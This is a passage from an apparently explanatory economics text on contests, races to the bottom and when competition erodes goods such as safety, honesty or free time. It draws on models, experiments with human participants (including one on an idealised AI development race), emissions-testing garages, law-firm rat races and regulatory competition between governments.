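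A laggard may also work harder than the leader. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) models an organization that watches two candidates over two stages and then promotes one. The winner of the first stage gets an advantage in the second. In this model, a candidate who starts with a known handicap works harder in the first stage than the other candidate, but not enough to cancel the handicap.

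Discouragement also fails on a rival that doesn't value the other good. The weaker rival in the raffle held back because each unit it kept was worth 1 to it. If kept units are worth nothing to it, it spends all 100, however poor its chances. With a prize of 100 and a = 4, the stronger rival then does best by raising its effort from 16 to 25, and it wins only half the time. Total effort rises from 32 to 125, more than the prize is worth. The ceiling from the opening section doesn't apply here because it assumed that rivals valued what they kept.

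Finally, a lead lets a firm relax only if the firm knows it is ahead. If one rival is four times as effective but both believe they are equal, each spends 25 instead of 16. Firms often keep their progress secret. *Preemption Games with Private Information*, which models races of this kind, finds that stronger patent rights don't necessarily lead firms to disclose more.

### An experiment on falling behind

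In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave when they can trade safety for speed. They paired participants online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each received 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each received 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

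The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

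The table shows the expected earnings of players who always make the same choice, alongside how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 against 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 against 5.4 | 56% |
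| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 against 5.4 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so there is no race to the bottom. At 60% and 90%, the Unsafe pair does far worse, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The rules partly explain this. Against a player who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice gives a lead of half a step, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

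Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Neither of their two preregistered predictions held up. Participants acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their taste for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate choice among gambles, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

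The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people responded to what their opponent had just done. When a participant's own last choice was Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each participant's first choice (p = 0.113). After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers found no clear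 effect of position in a simpler analysis that pooled all these situations. The effect of position is hard to separate from habit because people who often choose Unsafe move faster and so tend to be ahead.

The experiment also has limits as a model of real races. Setbacks harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so it can't show how people behave when a failure would harm others. Every participant had a rival, so it also can't measure how much competition itself added to unsafe choices. The races were short, the sums were small, and 44% of the participants came from one country, South Africa. The researchers warn that they can't treat the link between one round and the next as cause and effect. Their results support the claim that unsafe choices spread from one rival to another more strongly than the claim that laggards in general take more risks.

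### Judging how even a contest is

The simplest measure of evenness is how often each side wins when both put in the same effort. If the stronger side wins four times in five, its odds are 4 to 1, so a is 4. Where there are too few results to count, well-informed forecasts can be used instead. In the raffle, the effort to expect from each side is the prize multiplied by one side's chance of winning and then by the other's.

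In a raffle-like contest, a modest advantage for one side only slightly reduces the effort both sides spend. If one side is twice as effective, it wins two times in three, yet each side's effort falls only from 25 to about 22. Slightly misjudging how evenly matched the rivals are therefore does little harm. In a patent race without leapfrogging, however, even the smallest lead can determine whether the rivals race at all. Judging such a race requires knowing whether the laggard still has a stage in which to overtake and whether each side can see the other's progress.

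An analyst who overestimates the gap between rivals will see more effort than expected. If they believe a is 4 when a contest for a prize of 100 is actually even, they will forecast 16 units of effort from each side and observe 25. A prize of 156 would produce the same effort if a were 4, so the analyst could easily conclude that the prize is larger than they thought. They can distinguish the two explanations by checking how often the supposedly stronger side wins, which would be 80% of the time if a were 4 but only half the time if the contest is even.

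The usual sign that rivals have misjudged the gap between them is that nobody quits. In the two-stage patent race, a firm that falls behind should quit after its rival's first breakthrough. If it doesn't know about the breakthrough, or thinks it is about to catch up, it stays in. Two firms that never quit spend 105 on average for a patent worth 100.

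## What are the prize and the effort itself worth?

People who call a contest worthless may mean that the prize is small or that the effort produces nothing useful. A small prize limits the damage because it draws little effort, while useless effort increases the damage because all of it is wasted.

In the raffle, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize. If the prize is 10 units and the effort is useless, they spend 5 and society loses 5. If the prize is 100, they spend 50. Society then loses 50 if the effort is useless, but only 5 if each unit of effort brings society 0.9 units of benefit. The rivals spend 50 either way because their choices depend on what they can win, not on what their effort does for others.

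### Prizes large enough to consume everything

Rivals use up all their resources only if the prize is large compared with everything else they could do with them. In the raffle with two rivals, the prize must be worth at least four times what each of them owns, or 400 if each has 100 units. Few prizes are that large. The main exceptions are lasting advantage and survival.

Suppose the winner gains 20 units a year. If the advantage lasts one year, the prize is worth 20 and each rival spends 5. If it lasts forever, and the rivals discount future gains at 5% a year, the prize is worth 20/0.05 = 400, and both spend everything. A contest for permanent power can therefore consume all that the rivals have, even when the yearly gain is modest. The value of a permanent advantage depends heavily on how much the rivals care about the future. At a discount rate of 2%, it rises to 1,000.

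In a contest for survival, the loser also forfeits whatever it held back, as a conquered country might. Only the winner benefits from the units it kept, so a rival that spends x has an expected payoff of p × (V + 100 − x). In the raffle, each rival's equilibrium effort is then (V + 100)/3, up to the limit of 100. Both spend everything once V reaches 200, half the earlier threshold. Even if V is zero, each spends about 33 units for the chance to keep the other 67.

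Rivals can shrink a prize by sharing it. If the winner of 100 must give the loser 30, the winner keeps 70, only 40 more than the loser, and each rival spends 10 instead of 25. A windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to share extremely large profits, relies partly on this effect.

### What diminishing returns protect

In the examples so far, every unit kept is worth the same, including the last. That may be true of a company's cash, but it isn't true of sleep or free time. Someone with five free hours a day may give up one without much regret, but someone with only one left will be reluctant to lose it.

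Economists often represent this with a logarithm, which makes each halving of what remains equally painful. Count everything as a share of one rival's resources, so that 100 units become 1 and a prize of 400 becomes 4. A rival that gives up a share x then expects

p × V + ln(1 − x).

Giving up a little more costs the rival 1/(1 − x). That is 1 at the start, as before, but 2 when half is gone and 100 when 99% is gone. Between two equal rivals, a little more effort brings in rV/4 divided by x, by the same reasoning as in the equilibrium formula. Writing k for rV/4 and setting the gain equal to the cost gives

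k / x = 1 / (1 − x), and therefore x = k / (1 + k).

The table compares the two cases for the raffle, where r = 1.

| Prize, in units | k | Share given up if every kept unit is worth 1 | Share given up if the value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 25% | 20% |
| 400 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3,600 | 9 | 100% | 90% |
| 39,600 | 99 | 100% | 99% |

With logarithmic value, some always remains, though it may be too little to be much use. The prize has to grow about elevenfold to raise the loss from 90% to 99%.

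The logarithm is also a strong assumption, since it makes the last unit infinitely valuable. If the last unit is worth only ten times as much as the first, two rivals in the raffle give up everything once the prize reaches 4,000. Diminishing returns restrain a rival only if that rival bears the loss. A factory owner who lives far from the river may give up the last clean stretch as easily as the first.

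### When the contest spoils the prize

Sometimes the prize loses value as the rivals destroy the other good. Fishing crews that race to catch the most fish can end up with none left to catch, and drug companies that compete by skipping tests may win a market whose customers no longer trust drugs.

Suppose the prize shrinks in proportion to the average share of the other good that two rivals give up, and each unit they keep is again worth 1. In the raffle, a prize that starts at 400 now leads each rival to give up 33% of the other good instead of all of it. Neither gives up more than half, however large the prize is. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to bear half of any damage it does to the prize.

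More rivals weaken this protection. With ten, each has a one in ten chance of winning and expects to bear only a tenth of the damage it does, so the limit rises from 50% to 90%. The protection is stronger when each rival spoils only its own prize. Two rivals competing for 400 then give up 25% each, and never more than a third. Arizona and South Dakota came close to this case, because their cheap charters made investors wary of the companies that bought them.

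All of this assumes the rivals can foresee the damage. If customers discover the skipped tests only years later, the companies may compete as though the prize had kept its full value.

### From pure waste to useful effort

Let s be the benefit to society from one unit of effort. The unit would have been worth 1 if the rival had kept it, so the net loss is 1 − s. Effort that only moves wealth between people has an s of zero, and effort that does harm has a negative s.

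Guerra and colleagues sort contests in a similar way, by comparing T, the result's value to society, with V.

| Type of contest | Value to society | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | T is below zero | Crime; lobbying for inefficient laws |
| Unproductive | T is zero | Land disputes; lobbying that only redistributes |
| Semi-productive | T is between zero and V | Election campaigns; advertising |
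| Productive | T equals V | Exploring for natural resources; some research |
| Super-productive | T is above V | Products that are worth more to buyers than they cost |

They suggest that the super-productive type, which includes competition between bakers, may be the most common, because sellers in most markets can't capture everything their product is worth to buyers.

In a patent race, firms can do too much research even when the discovery is valuable, though the waste may be small. Suppose the patent is worth 100, and the research is hard enough that two firms each spend 22 units and each have a one-in-three chance of making the discovery, leaving a one-in-three chance that neither does. If one firm spends another unit, its own chance rises by 1 percentage point, which is worth 1 to the firm. But half of that increase comes out of the other firm's chance, so the chance that anyone makes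 the discovery rises by only half a point. If society also values the discovery at 100, the extra unit is worth only 0.5 to society.

The race as a whole still produces a net gain of about 22 units, because the firms spend 44 for a two-thirds chance of something worth 100. Society could have gained at most about 28, if each firm had spent 12.5. The waste is therefore roughly 6 units, and an analyst who counted all 44 would greatly overstate it.

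Adding a third firm increases the excess. Each firm spends 18 units instead of 22, but the total rises from 44 to 54. The last unit is then worth its cost only if society values the discovery at about 262 or more, up from 200 with two firms. Spillovers, where one firm's research also helps its rival, have the opposite effect. If a unit of research helps the rival half as much as it helps the firm that pays for it, two firms do too little research even when society values the discovery at only 100.

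Many real contests mix these kinds of effort. A drug company may spend money on trials, advertising and lobbying in the same year, and each has its own value of s. Even useful effort can use up the other good completely. If researchers give up every evening to find a cure, society may gain more than the evenings were worth, but the researchers still lose all of that free time.

### Rat races

In a rat race, people work too hard to prove something about themselves. The idea comes from Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). In his example, workers on a production line share the value of what they make, some are more willing to work hard than others, and employers can't tell which. Rebitzer and Taylor, two economists who later tested the idea, describe the example as deliberately unrealistic.

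Suppose hard workers produce 100 a day and the others 60, and nine workers in ten are hard workers. Every firm has the same mix and pays everyone the average, 96. One firm then speeds up its line slightly. The added discomfort, minus the value of the extra output, is equivalent to a pay cut of 2 for a hard worker and 6 for anyone else. The firm can now pay 100, because only hard workers want to join. They end up with the equivalent of 98, while the others would get 94 and are better off staying where they are.

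Other firms lose their hard workers and can soon pay only 60. Their remaining workers want to move to the faster line too. To keep them out, the faster firm has to speed up until the effort of working on the line offsets more than 40 of their pay. If it offsets 42 of their pay, it offsets 14 of a hard worker's. Hard workers end up with 86 and the others with 60, although everyone had 96 at the start.

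No firm can easily slow its line alone. Rebitzer and Taylor explain that a firm that did so while others kept theirs fast would attract many workers who want to work less hard. If all the firms slowed down together, those workers would spread out and each firm would get only a few.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for the same pattern in large American law firms. Young lawyers there start as salaried associates, and those promoted to partner share the profits. Sharing weakens a partner's incentive to work. In a firm with 50 partners, one who brings in another $1,000 keeps only $20 of it. The partners therefore want colleagues who would work long hours anyway, and they use billable hours to judge which associates would. Associates who would prefer shorter hours have to work long ones to hide that preference.

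The researchers surveyed associates at two large law firms on the East Coast. Most said they would like to work less for correspondingly lower pay, but their willingness to do so depended on how much other associates worked. Partners treated long hours as evidence of motivation when deciding on promotions. These findings fit a rat race. In an ordinary labour market, a firm could attract these lawyers by offering shorter hours for less money, and their choices would depend little on how much their colleagues worked.

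The survey covered only two firms, and it can't show what the associates would do if someone made them the offer. Dissatisfaction with hours seems to extend beyond those firms. The ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches* describes a later online poll in which 84.2% of 2,377 associates were willing to earn less in exchange for lower billable-hour requirements. About 32% wanted a cut of 20%, and about 28% a cut of 10%. But the poll was unscientific, and unhappy associates may have been the most likely to answer.

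Long hours can also lead to higher wages at another employer. Rebitzer and Taylor describe a study by Dora Gicheva of people who had taken the entrance test for business school. Working longer hours when young went with faster wage growth later, but only among those who worked at least 48 hours a week. This would make sense if only unusually long hours impress employers, but ambitious people may both work longer and earn more for reasons other than their hours.

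### Positional goods

People can also overwork to keep up with what their neighbours buy. The economist Robert Frank calls a good positional when its value to the owner depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. He reports that in one of his thought experiments, most people choose a house of 3,000 square feet where everyone else has 2,000 over a house of 4,000 where everyone else has 6,000. But most choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one.

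If these answers reflect how people behave, houses are more positional than free time, and people will work too much to buy bigger ones. Suppose a household gives up a unit of free time for extra space that it values at 1, and 0.6 of that value comes from comparison with the neighbours. Once all the neighbours do the same, the comparison cancels out and each household is left with 0.4. For this kind of effort, s is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6 per unit.

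In *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, Kovvali and Masur (2025) use both mechanisms to explain American overwork. A worker who puts in more hours forces colleagues to do the same if they want to stay in line for promotion, and spending the extra income can burden other consumers. They cite averages of 1,804 hours worked per year in the United States and 1,607 in Japan.

That difference alone doesn't show a race to the bottom, since taxes, culture and a taste for income also affect working hours. Kovvali and Masur argue that a sizeable group of Americans works too much, partly because many occupations offer only full-time work, but they don't claim that the typical American does.

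### What if people like to compete?

Some of the effort people put into a contest isn't a loss, because they enjoy it or value what it does for them. A runner who would train eight hours a week for pleasure, but trains twenty to keep up with rivals, loses nothing on the first eight. The runner trains the other twelve because of the contest, and those hours are a loss to the extent that the runner would rather have spent them on something else.

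Enjoying the activity is also different from enjoying victory. A runner who likes running minds the effort less, while one who likes beating others has a larger prize to run for, as do rivals who share that taste. Suppose two people enter a raffle for a prize worth 100, and winning would give either of them pleasure worth another 20. The prize is then worth 120 to them, and each spends 30 instead of 25. The pleasure is worth 10 to each on average, but the extra spending uses up half of that.

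Measuring how much effort rivalry adds requires a comparison with the effort people would make anyway. In *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) hired students to test a computer program for a professor. Everyone received $25 for at least 10 minutes of work and could stay for up to 40. Some had no further incentive, while others worked in groups of four in which the person with the highest output won $30.

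With no bonus, more than 58% of the students stayed longer than 11 minutes, but only 7% stayed for the full 40. With the $30 prize, 55% stayed to the end, and overall effort was more than 80% higher. So the students would have made at most about 56% of that effort without the prize.

The rest of the effort was a response to pay rather than rivalry, however. Students who were paid for their own output, with nobody to beat, worked about as much as those competing for the prize, and the employer got useful work for the money. To find out what rivals add, a researcher has to compare the contest with an equally good reward that doesn't depend on beating anyone. Cutting the prize from $30 to $15 didn't significantly change effort, which doesn't fit the prediction that effort rises in proportion to the prize. The 40-minute limit may have hidden some of the difference, since more than half of those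 competing for $30 reached it.

Contests can also help identify the best candidate. James Broughel argued in a 2024 essay for Econlib, an economics website, that when two equally qualified executives compete to become chief executive, the loser's effort is largely wasted. A reader asked in reply how else the company would choose, since a bad choice could ruin it.

The reply justifies having some contest, but not necessarily one that takes a lot of effort. In the raffle, a candidate who is four times as effective wins 80% of the time whether both candidates put in 16 units of effort or just 1. The company would learn just as much from a sixteenth of the effort. If winning depends on the gap in effort instead of the ratio, a smaller contest would reveal less, and some of the extra effort would help the company make a better choice.

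### Estimating the two values

An analyst can estimate the prize by comparing the outcomes of winners and losers. If a partner in a law firm earns $400,000 a year more than a similar lawyer who missed promotion, and the difference lasts 20 years, the promotion is worth about $5 million at a discount rate of 5%. Using the partner's whole income would exaggerate the prize, because the loser also finds a job. When a government auctions a licence, the winning bid is a direct but rough estimate of the licence's worth to the bidders.

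To judge whether rivals would give up all of something to win the prize, the analyst also needs to know how much they value the last of it. Someone with thirty hours of free time a week may sell one for $50 but refuse $1,000 for the last one, so the price people accept for a small sacrifice is a poor guide to what they would accept for a total one.

The most useful way to judge what the effort is worth is to ask what everyone would lose if all the rivals cut back equally. Kovvali and Masur cite some evidence from a trial of a four-day week at seventy British employers, most of which reported no loss of productivity. The employers were judging their own results, but if they were right, the fifth day had been adding very little.

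Surveys can separate the competitive part by asking each question twice. Suppose an associate would give up $20 of pay to work an hour less if nobody else did, and $60 if all the other associates did the same. The $40 difference is what the associate would pay to avoid falling behind. Landers and colleagues used the same contrast to ask how an associate's choice depended on others' hours.

In a research race, the most likely mistake is to credit the extra effort with the whole value of the discovery. Suppose a drug is worth 10 a year to patients for 20 years, and competition costs the firms another 30 but brings the drug two years sooner. Patients gain 20 from the extra effort, so s is about 0.67 and society loses 10 overall. An analyst who credited the race with all 20 years of benefit would put s at 6.7 and conclude that the firms should race harder.

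## Can the other good be traded for an advantage, and who bears its loss?

Competition erodes a good only if a rival gains an advantage by giving it up. The calculations so far assume that every unit of the other good a rival gives up becomes a unit of effort, but real goods don't always convert one for one. A restaurant that stops cleaning its kitchen saves an hour of work every night, but it will close once enough customers fall ill.

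Some goods make it harder to win. The rats' art took time that a stricter sect spent looking for food. Other goods make no difference to who wins, such as the choir a carmaker's engineers sing in on Sundays, so competition gives nobody a reason to give them up. Still others help. Customers can taste good bread, and a bank known for honesty attracts deposits more easily, so competition gives bakers a reason to make better bread and banks a reason to be more honest.

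### When the first cuts help and the last ones ruin

The same good can hinder winning while a rival has plenty of it and help once little is left. Suppose a firm divides 100 hours between getting its product out quickly and checking that it works. Buyers want the product soon but avoid one that breaks, so the firm's strength is

speed³ × care,

where the cube makes speed count for more. Strength takes the place of tickets in the raffle. The table shows how the firm would fare against a rival that spends 75 hours on speed and 25 on care.

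| Hours of speed | Hours of care | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 37% |
| 70 | 30 | 49% |
| 75 | 25 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 49% |
| 90 | 10 | 41% |
| 99 | 1 | 8% |

A firm that starts with 50 hours of care gains by cutting it. Between 30 and 20 hours, the level of care hardly affects who wins, and below 20 hours each further cut hurts the firm more. Competition therefore pushes care down to 25 hours and no further, however large the prize. That may still be too little for the public, since it is only the amount that wins the most customers.

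This result holds only if buyers insist on some speed and some care. If strength were 3 × speed + care, extra speed could make up for a lack of care, and rivals would cut care to zero. *Moloch* centres on this distinction between needing both goods and being able to substitute one for the other.

Early cuts are a poor guide to later ones. A firm that inspects every part three times may drop the third inspection without letting through more defects. That doesn't show that the next cut will be just as harmless, or that the firm will keep cutting until it inspects nothing.

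### What buyers can see

Care helps the firm in the table only because buyers notice when products break. If they didn't notice, strength would depend on speed alone and care would fall to zero. Alexander's example is a toxic pesticide that raises coffee yields but makes drinkers ill. The drinkers don't know about it, and the government hasn't yet regulated it. Growers normally have to please drinkers to sell coffee, but here they can sell more by using a pesticide that harms them.

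Whether a grower uses the pesticide depends on the chance of being found out. If the pesticide adds $20,000 a year to profits and discovery would cost the grower $400,000 in lost business, using it is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 5% a year. If the illness takes ten years to appear, a grower who plans to sell the plantation in five has little to fear.

The blogger thezvi replies in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that poisons don't keep making their way into the coffee. That is a fair point against anyone who expects the worst in every market, and food laws and importers' tests probably explain much of why coffee stays safe. But the evidence for thezvi's point includes only poisons that somebody has found.

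Buyers also need to know whom to blame. If drinkers learn only that coffee from one region makes people ill, they will avoid every grower there, and the careful growers will lose as much as the careless ones. A label that buyers trust lets careful growers profit from their care. In the model in *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking*, firms earn more when some avoid child labour and others don't, because they then compete less directly. Banning imports made with child labour lowers the profits of both kinds of firm in the model. A market divided this way protects some children even if the firms don't care about them, but it leaves others at work. It also requires buyers to tell the products apart, and they can't see whether a child sewed a shirt by looking at it.

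### How sharing a loss makes it easier to cause

Five equally strong firms compete in a raffle for a prize of 400. A firm that skips some of its safety checks becomes 10% more effective, but its failures frighten customers away from the whole industry. The total harm from one firm's cut, L, is 20. The n firms share this harm equally, so each bears L/n, which is 4 here.

A firm that cuts alone raises its chance of winning from 20% to 21.6%, which is worth 6.3. It counts only the 4 units of harm it bears itself, so it comes out 2.3 ahead, while the other four firms together lose 22.3. If the other four have already cut, the fifth gains 5.9 by joining them, which is still more than the 4 it loses. All five therefore cut. Each firm's chance of winning returns to 20%, but each now bears 4 units of harm from each of the five cuts, a total loss of 20.

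The table shows how the decision changes with the number of rivals.

| Rivals | What a lone cut gains the firm | Its share of the harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | Keeps the checks |
| 3 | 8.6 | 6.7 | Cuts |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4 | Cuts |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2 | Cuts |

Each rival's share of the harm, L/n, shrinks as rivals join, but so does the gain from cutting, because each rival starts with a smaller chance of winning. Adding rivals therefore strengthens the incentive to cut less than the fall in L/n alone would suggest. In this raffle, being the only one to cut benefits a rival if L is below about 19 when there are two rivals, and below about 36 when there are ten. Above 40, it never does, however many rivals there are. AI developers who share the risk of a disaster face a similar calculation.

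Bearing only part of the harm it causes can be enough to stop the firm from cutting its checks. With five rivals, it bears 20% of L. If courts or insurers raised that to 32%, its loss would be 6.4, slightly more than it gains by cutting, so it would keep its checks.

When the harm falls entirely on people outside the industry, a firm bears none of it and will sacrifice the other good even if it has only one rival. A firm with no rivals might do the same to save money. Pollution or an unsafe product by itself is therefore weak evidence of a race. To show that competition is responsible, researchers need to compare firms that face more of it with firms that face less.

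### Garages that sell a pass

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues made that comparison in New York State, where drivers take their cars to licensed private garages for emissions tests. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. Above all, customers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the exhaust.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each one. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 after controlling for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. About 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival corresponded to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have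 failed. The first rival had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

Garages with many neighbours might differ from isolated ones in other ways, but two further comparisons suggest that competition is the more likely cause of their higher pass rates. First, 442 of the garages tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a university or a police department. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

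The second comparison uses a quirk of the test, which reads a car's onboard computer. A mechanic can erase the fault codes, but this also resets several of the car's self-checks, and a car with too many unfinished self-checks can't pass. The rules allow two unfinished checks for model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so it is harder to pass a newer car by cheating. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The customers and rivals were much the same for both groups, but garages could more easily trade honesty for business with the older cars.

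New garages, those in their first year, responded most to competition. Each nearby rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead the race to the bottom. Yet among garages with no rivals nearby, new ones had a pass rate about one point lower than established ones. By these estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only where they had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, and the average number of rivals was 1.6.

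The effect of one more rival looks small compared with total cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of cars that should fail. But a garage with no rival within 0.2 miles may still have rivals half a mile away, so the figures don't show how a true monopoly would behave.

Bennett and colleagues also describe a 2010 study of American liver-transplant centres by Jason Snyder, one of the co-authors. Patients in intensive care had priority for a liver, and centres that faced competition put patients there who didn't need it. Because rival centres did the same, the effect on patients' health was negligible. Livers were allocated much as they would have been if every centre had been honest, so the centres gave up their honesty without gaining any lasting advantage.

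### Forty-five experiments on competition and morals

One would expect competition to do harm in emissions testing. To find out whether competition makes people behave worse in general, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive condition and a control. Of the 95 teams that submitted designs, the organizers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those delivered working software. The organizers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs, about 400 to each.

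In one design, participants solved puzzles and received £0.10 for every correct answer they reported, true or not. In the competitive condition, they earned another £0.70 if they reported more correct answers than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, the best performer in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

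Across all 45 designs, competition worsened behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations (95% interval 0.027 to 0.144). Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the competitor would be the less moral of the two about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. By the study's strict standard, behaviour was clearly worse under competition in four designs and clearly better in one.

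The differences between the designs were larger than the average effect. A team running a randomly chosen design could expect a result anywhere from 0.48 standard deviations worse to 0.31 better. A single experiment in this field is therefore weak evidence of whether competition in general helps or harms.

In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a participant win, while in the other 19 it could not. If people behave worse only when it helps them win, the first group should show a larger effect. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference, but they warn that they had limited statistical power to detect one. The designs also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is much less clean than the comparison of older and newer cars in New York.

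Each experiment was also short and pitted strangers against each other online for small sums. A participant who stayed honest lost a bonus, whereas a garage that stays honest may lose customers year after year. The experiments are good evidence that competing does not by itself make most people much less moral, but weaker evidence of what firms do once their rivals have started to cheat.

One of the teams reported in The Conversation (2023) that only the losers of its competition became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations. The team had not planned this analysis, and nobody had yet replicated it. With 45 teams looking through their data, some striking patterns will appear by chance.

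### Decent owners in a tight market

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) explains how competition could spread bad conduct without making anyone greedier. Shleifer assumes that owners value behaving ethically and spend more on it when they are richer. Suppose an owner will give up a tenth of profits to avoid hiring children, and that hiring adults instead costs an extra 8. With a profit of 100, the owner will give up as much as 10, and so hires adults. If rivals hire children and cut their prices, the owner's profit may fall to 50. The owner will then give up only 5, and so hires children too.

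The argument applies only when the bad conduct lowers costs or raises revenue. Shleifer illustrates this with two kinds of bribe. A bribe that lets an importer avoid a tariff saves money, so competing importers have to bribe too or lose sales. A bribe that an official demands for a permit the firm is already entitled to adds to the firm's costs, so competition between firms doesn't spread it, and the firm has a reason to complain. Where officials have to buy their posts, however, both kinds can spread, because only those who plan to collect bribes can afford the price.

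Country-level evidence suggests the opposite. Alexeev and Song describe earlier studies in which countries with more competitive markets had less corruption. They note that these studies covered few countries, relied on subjective ratings, and measured competition indirectly, for example by the share of imports in the economy. A single national rating is also unlikely to distinguish bribes that save firms money from bribes that cost them money.

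Shleifer doubts that customers will solve the problem, because most of them want cheap shoes and don't ask who made them. He thinks persuasion works best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it survive paying more for labour. He still expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour. The paper supports this with examples but doesn't test it or estimate how long the improvement takes. Growth also can't reverse some losses, such as the extinction of a species, even if it lets a country take its children out of factories.

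### When governments compete on rules

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) showed that governments can compete for factories without letting their air and water get dirtier. In its model, local officials choose a tax on capital and a standard for the local environment, and a looser standard attracts capital that raises wages. If all residents are workers with the same interests and decide by majority vote, they set the tax at zero and choose the standard that is best for society. The same people breathe the dirtier air and receive the higher wages, so they have no reason to accept more pollution than the extra wages are worth to them.

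Suppose a clean river is worth 50 to a town, and the rule that keeps it clean costs the town 40 in lost output and wages. The town keeps the rule. If the town also taxes factories, and the rule drives away 15 in tax revenue, the rule costs the town 55, so the town drops it. Other towns collect that 15, so the country as a whole gives up a clean river worth 50 to save 40. Even without a tax, the town drops the rule if half of the river's benefit goes to people downstream, because it then counts only 25 of the 50.

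Later work confirms that the efficient outcome depends on its assumptions. Kunce and Shogren (2005), in *On Efficiency of Decentralized Environmental Regulation*, argue that this outcome is fragile. Yamagishi shows that standards become too loose when pollution crosses borders and governments compete on both taxes and rules. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* rejects the race to the bottom as a general argument for national minimum standards but accepts that harm to other states can justify national rules. Oates points out in *Thinking About Environmental Federalism* that the theory doesn't establish how large the damage is, and that there is little systematic evidence of a race.

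### Races that failed to start

According to The American Prospect (2001), firms seldom chose their locations on the basis of environmental rules, so an American state that relaxed its rules in the 1990s would have attracted little business in return. A race among states to relax them had seemed likely. After the federal government sued a large pork producer in Virginia and accused the state's governor of lax enforcement, the *New York Times* warned that such enforcement could create pollution havens and punish more careful states. The American Prospect called this picture far too simple, in part because three decades of national rules and growing public concern had given pollution more weight in state politics.

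Standards for car exhaust rose. Lax rules at home don't help a carmaker sell in a country that bans high-emission cars. David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* describes how standards can rise. California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, and carmakers had to meet them to sell there. Firms that had already paid for cleaner cars then had less reason to resist strict rules elsewhere. The United States had introduced national limits in 1970, and Reason's *Regulatory Races* reports a 2013 study by Eri Saikawa in which 65 countries, 34 of them developing, had chosen to regulate car emissions.

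This protection works mainly for what an importing country can check. An inspector can test a car's exhaust at the border but can't tell from a steel beam how much smoke the mill gave off. Rising product standards are therefore weak evidence about factory standards. Scholars also disagree about which direction is better. Peter Swire explains that Vogel expected competition between governments to produce stricter environmental rules, while Richard Revesz expected looser ones and thought they would often be more efficient.

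*Regulatory Races* (2016), the broadest review of the evidence, covers rules on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. Carruthers and Lamoreaux find that a race occurs only if firms move in response to differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. Both conditions hold only rarely. The trade in company charters met them unusually well, because a company could change its charter without moving its factories.

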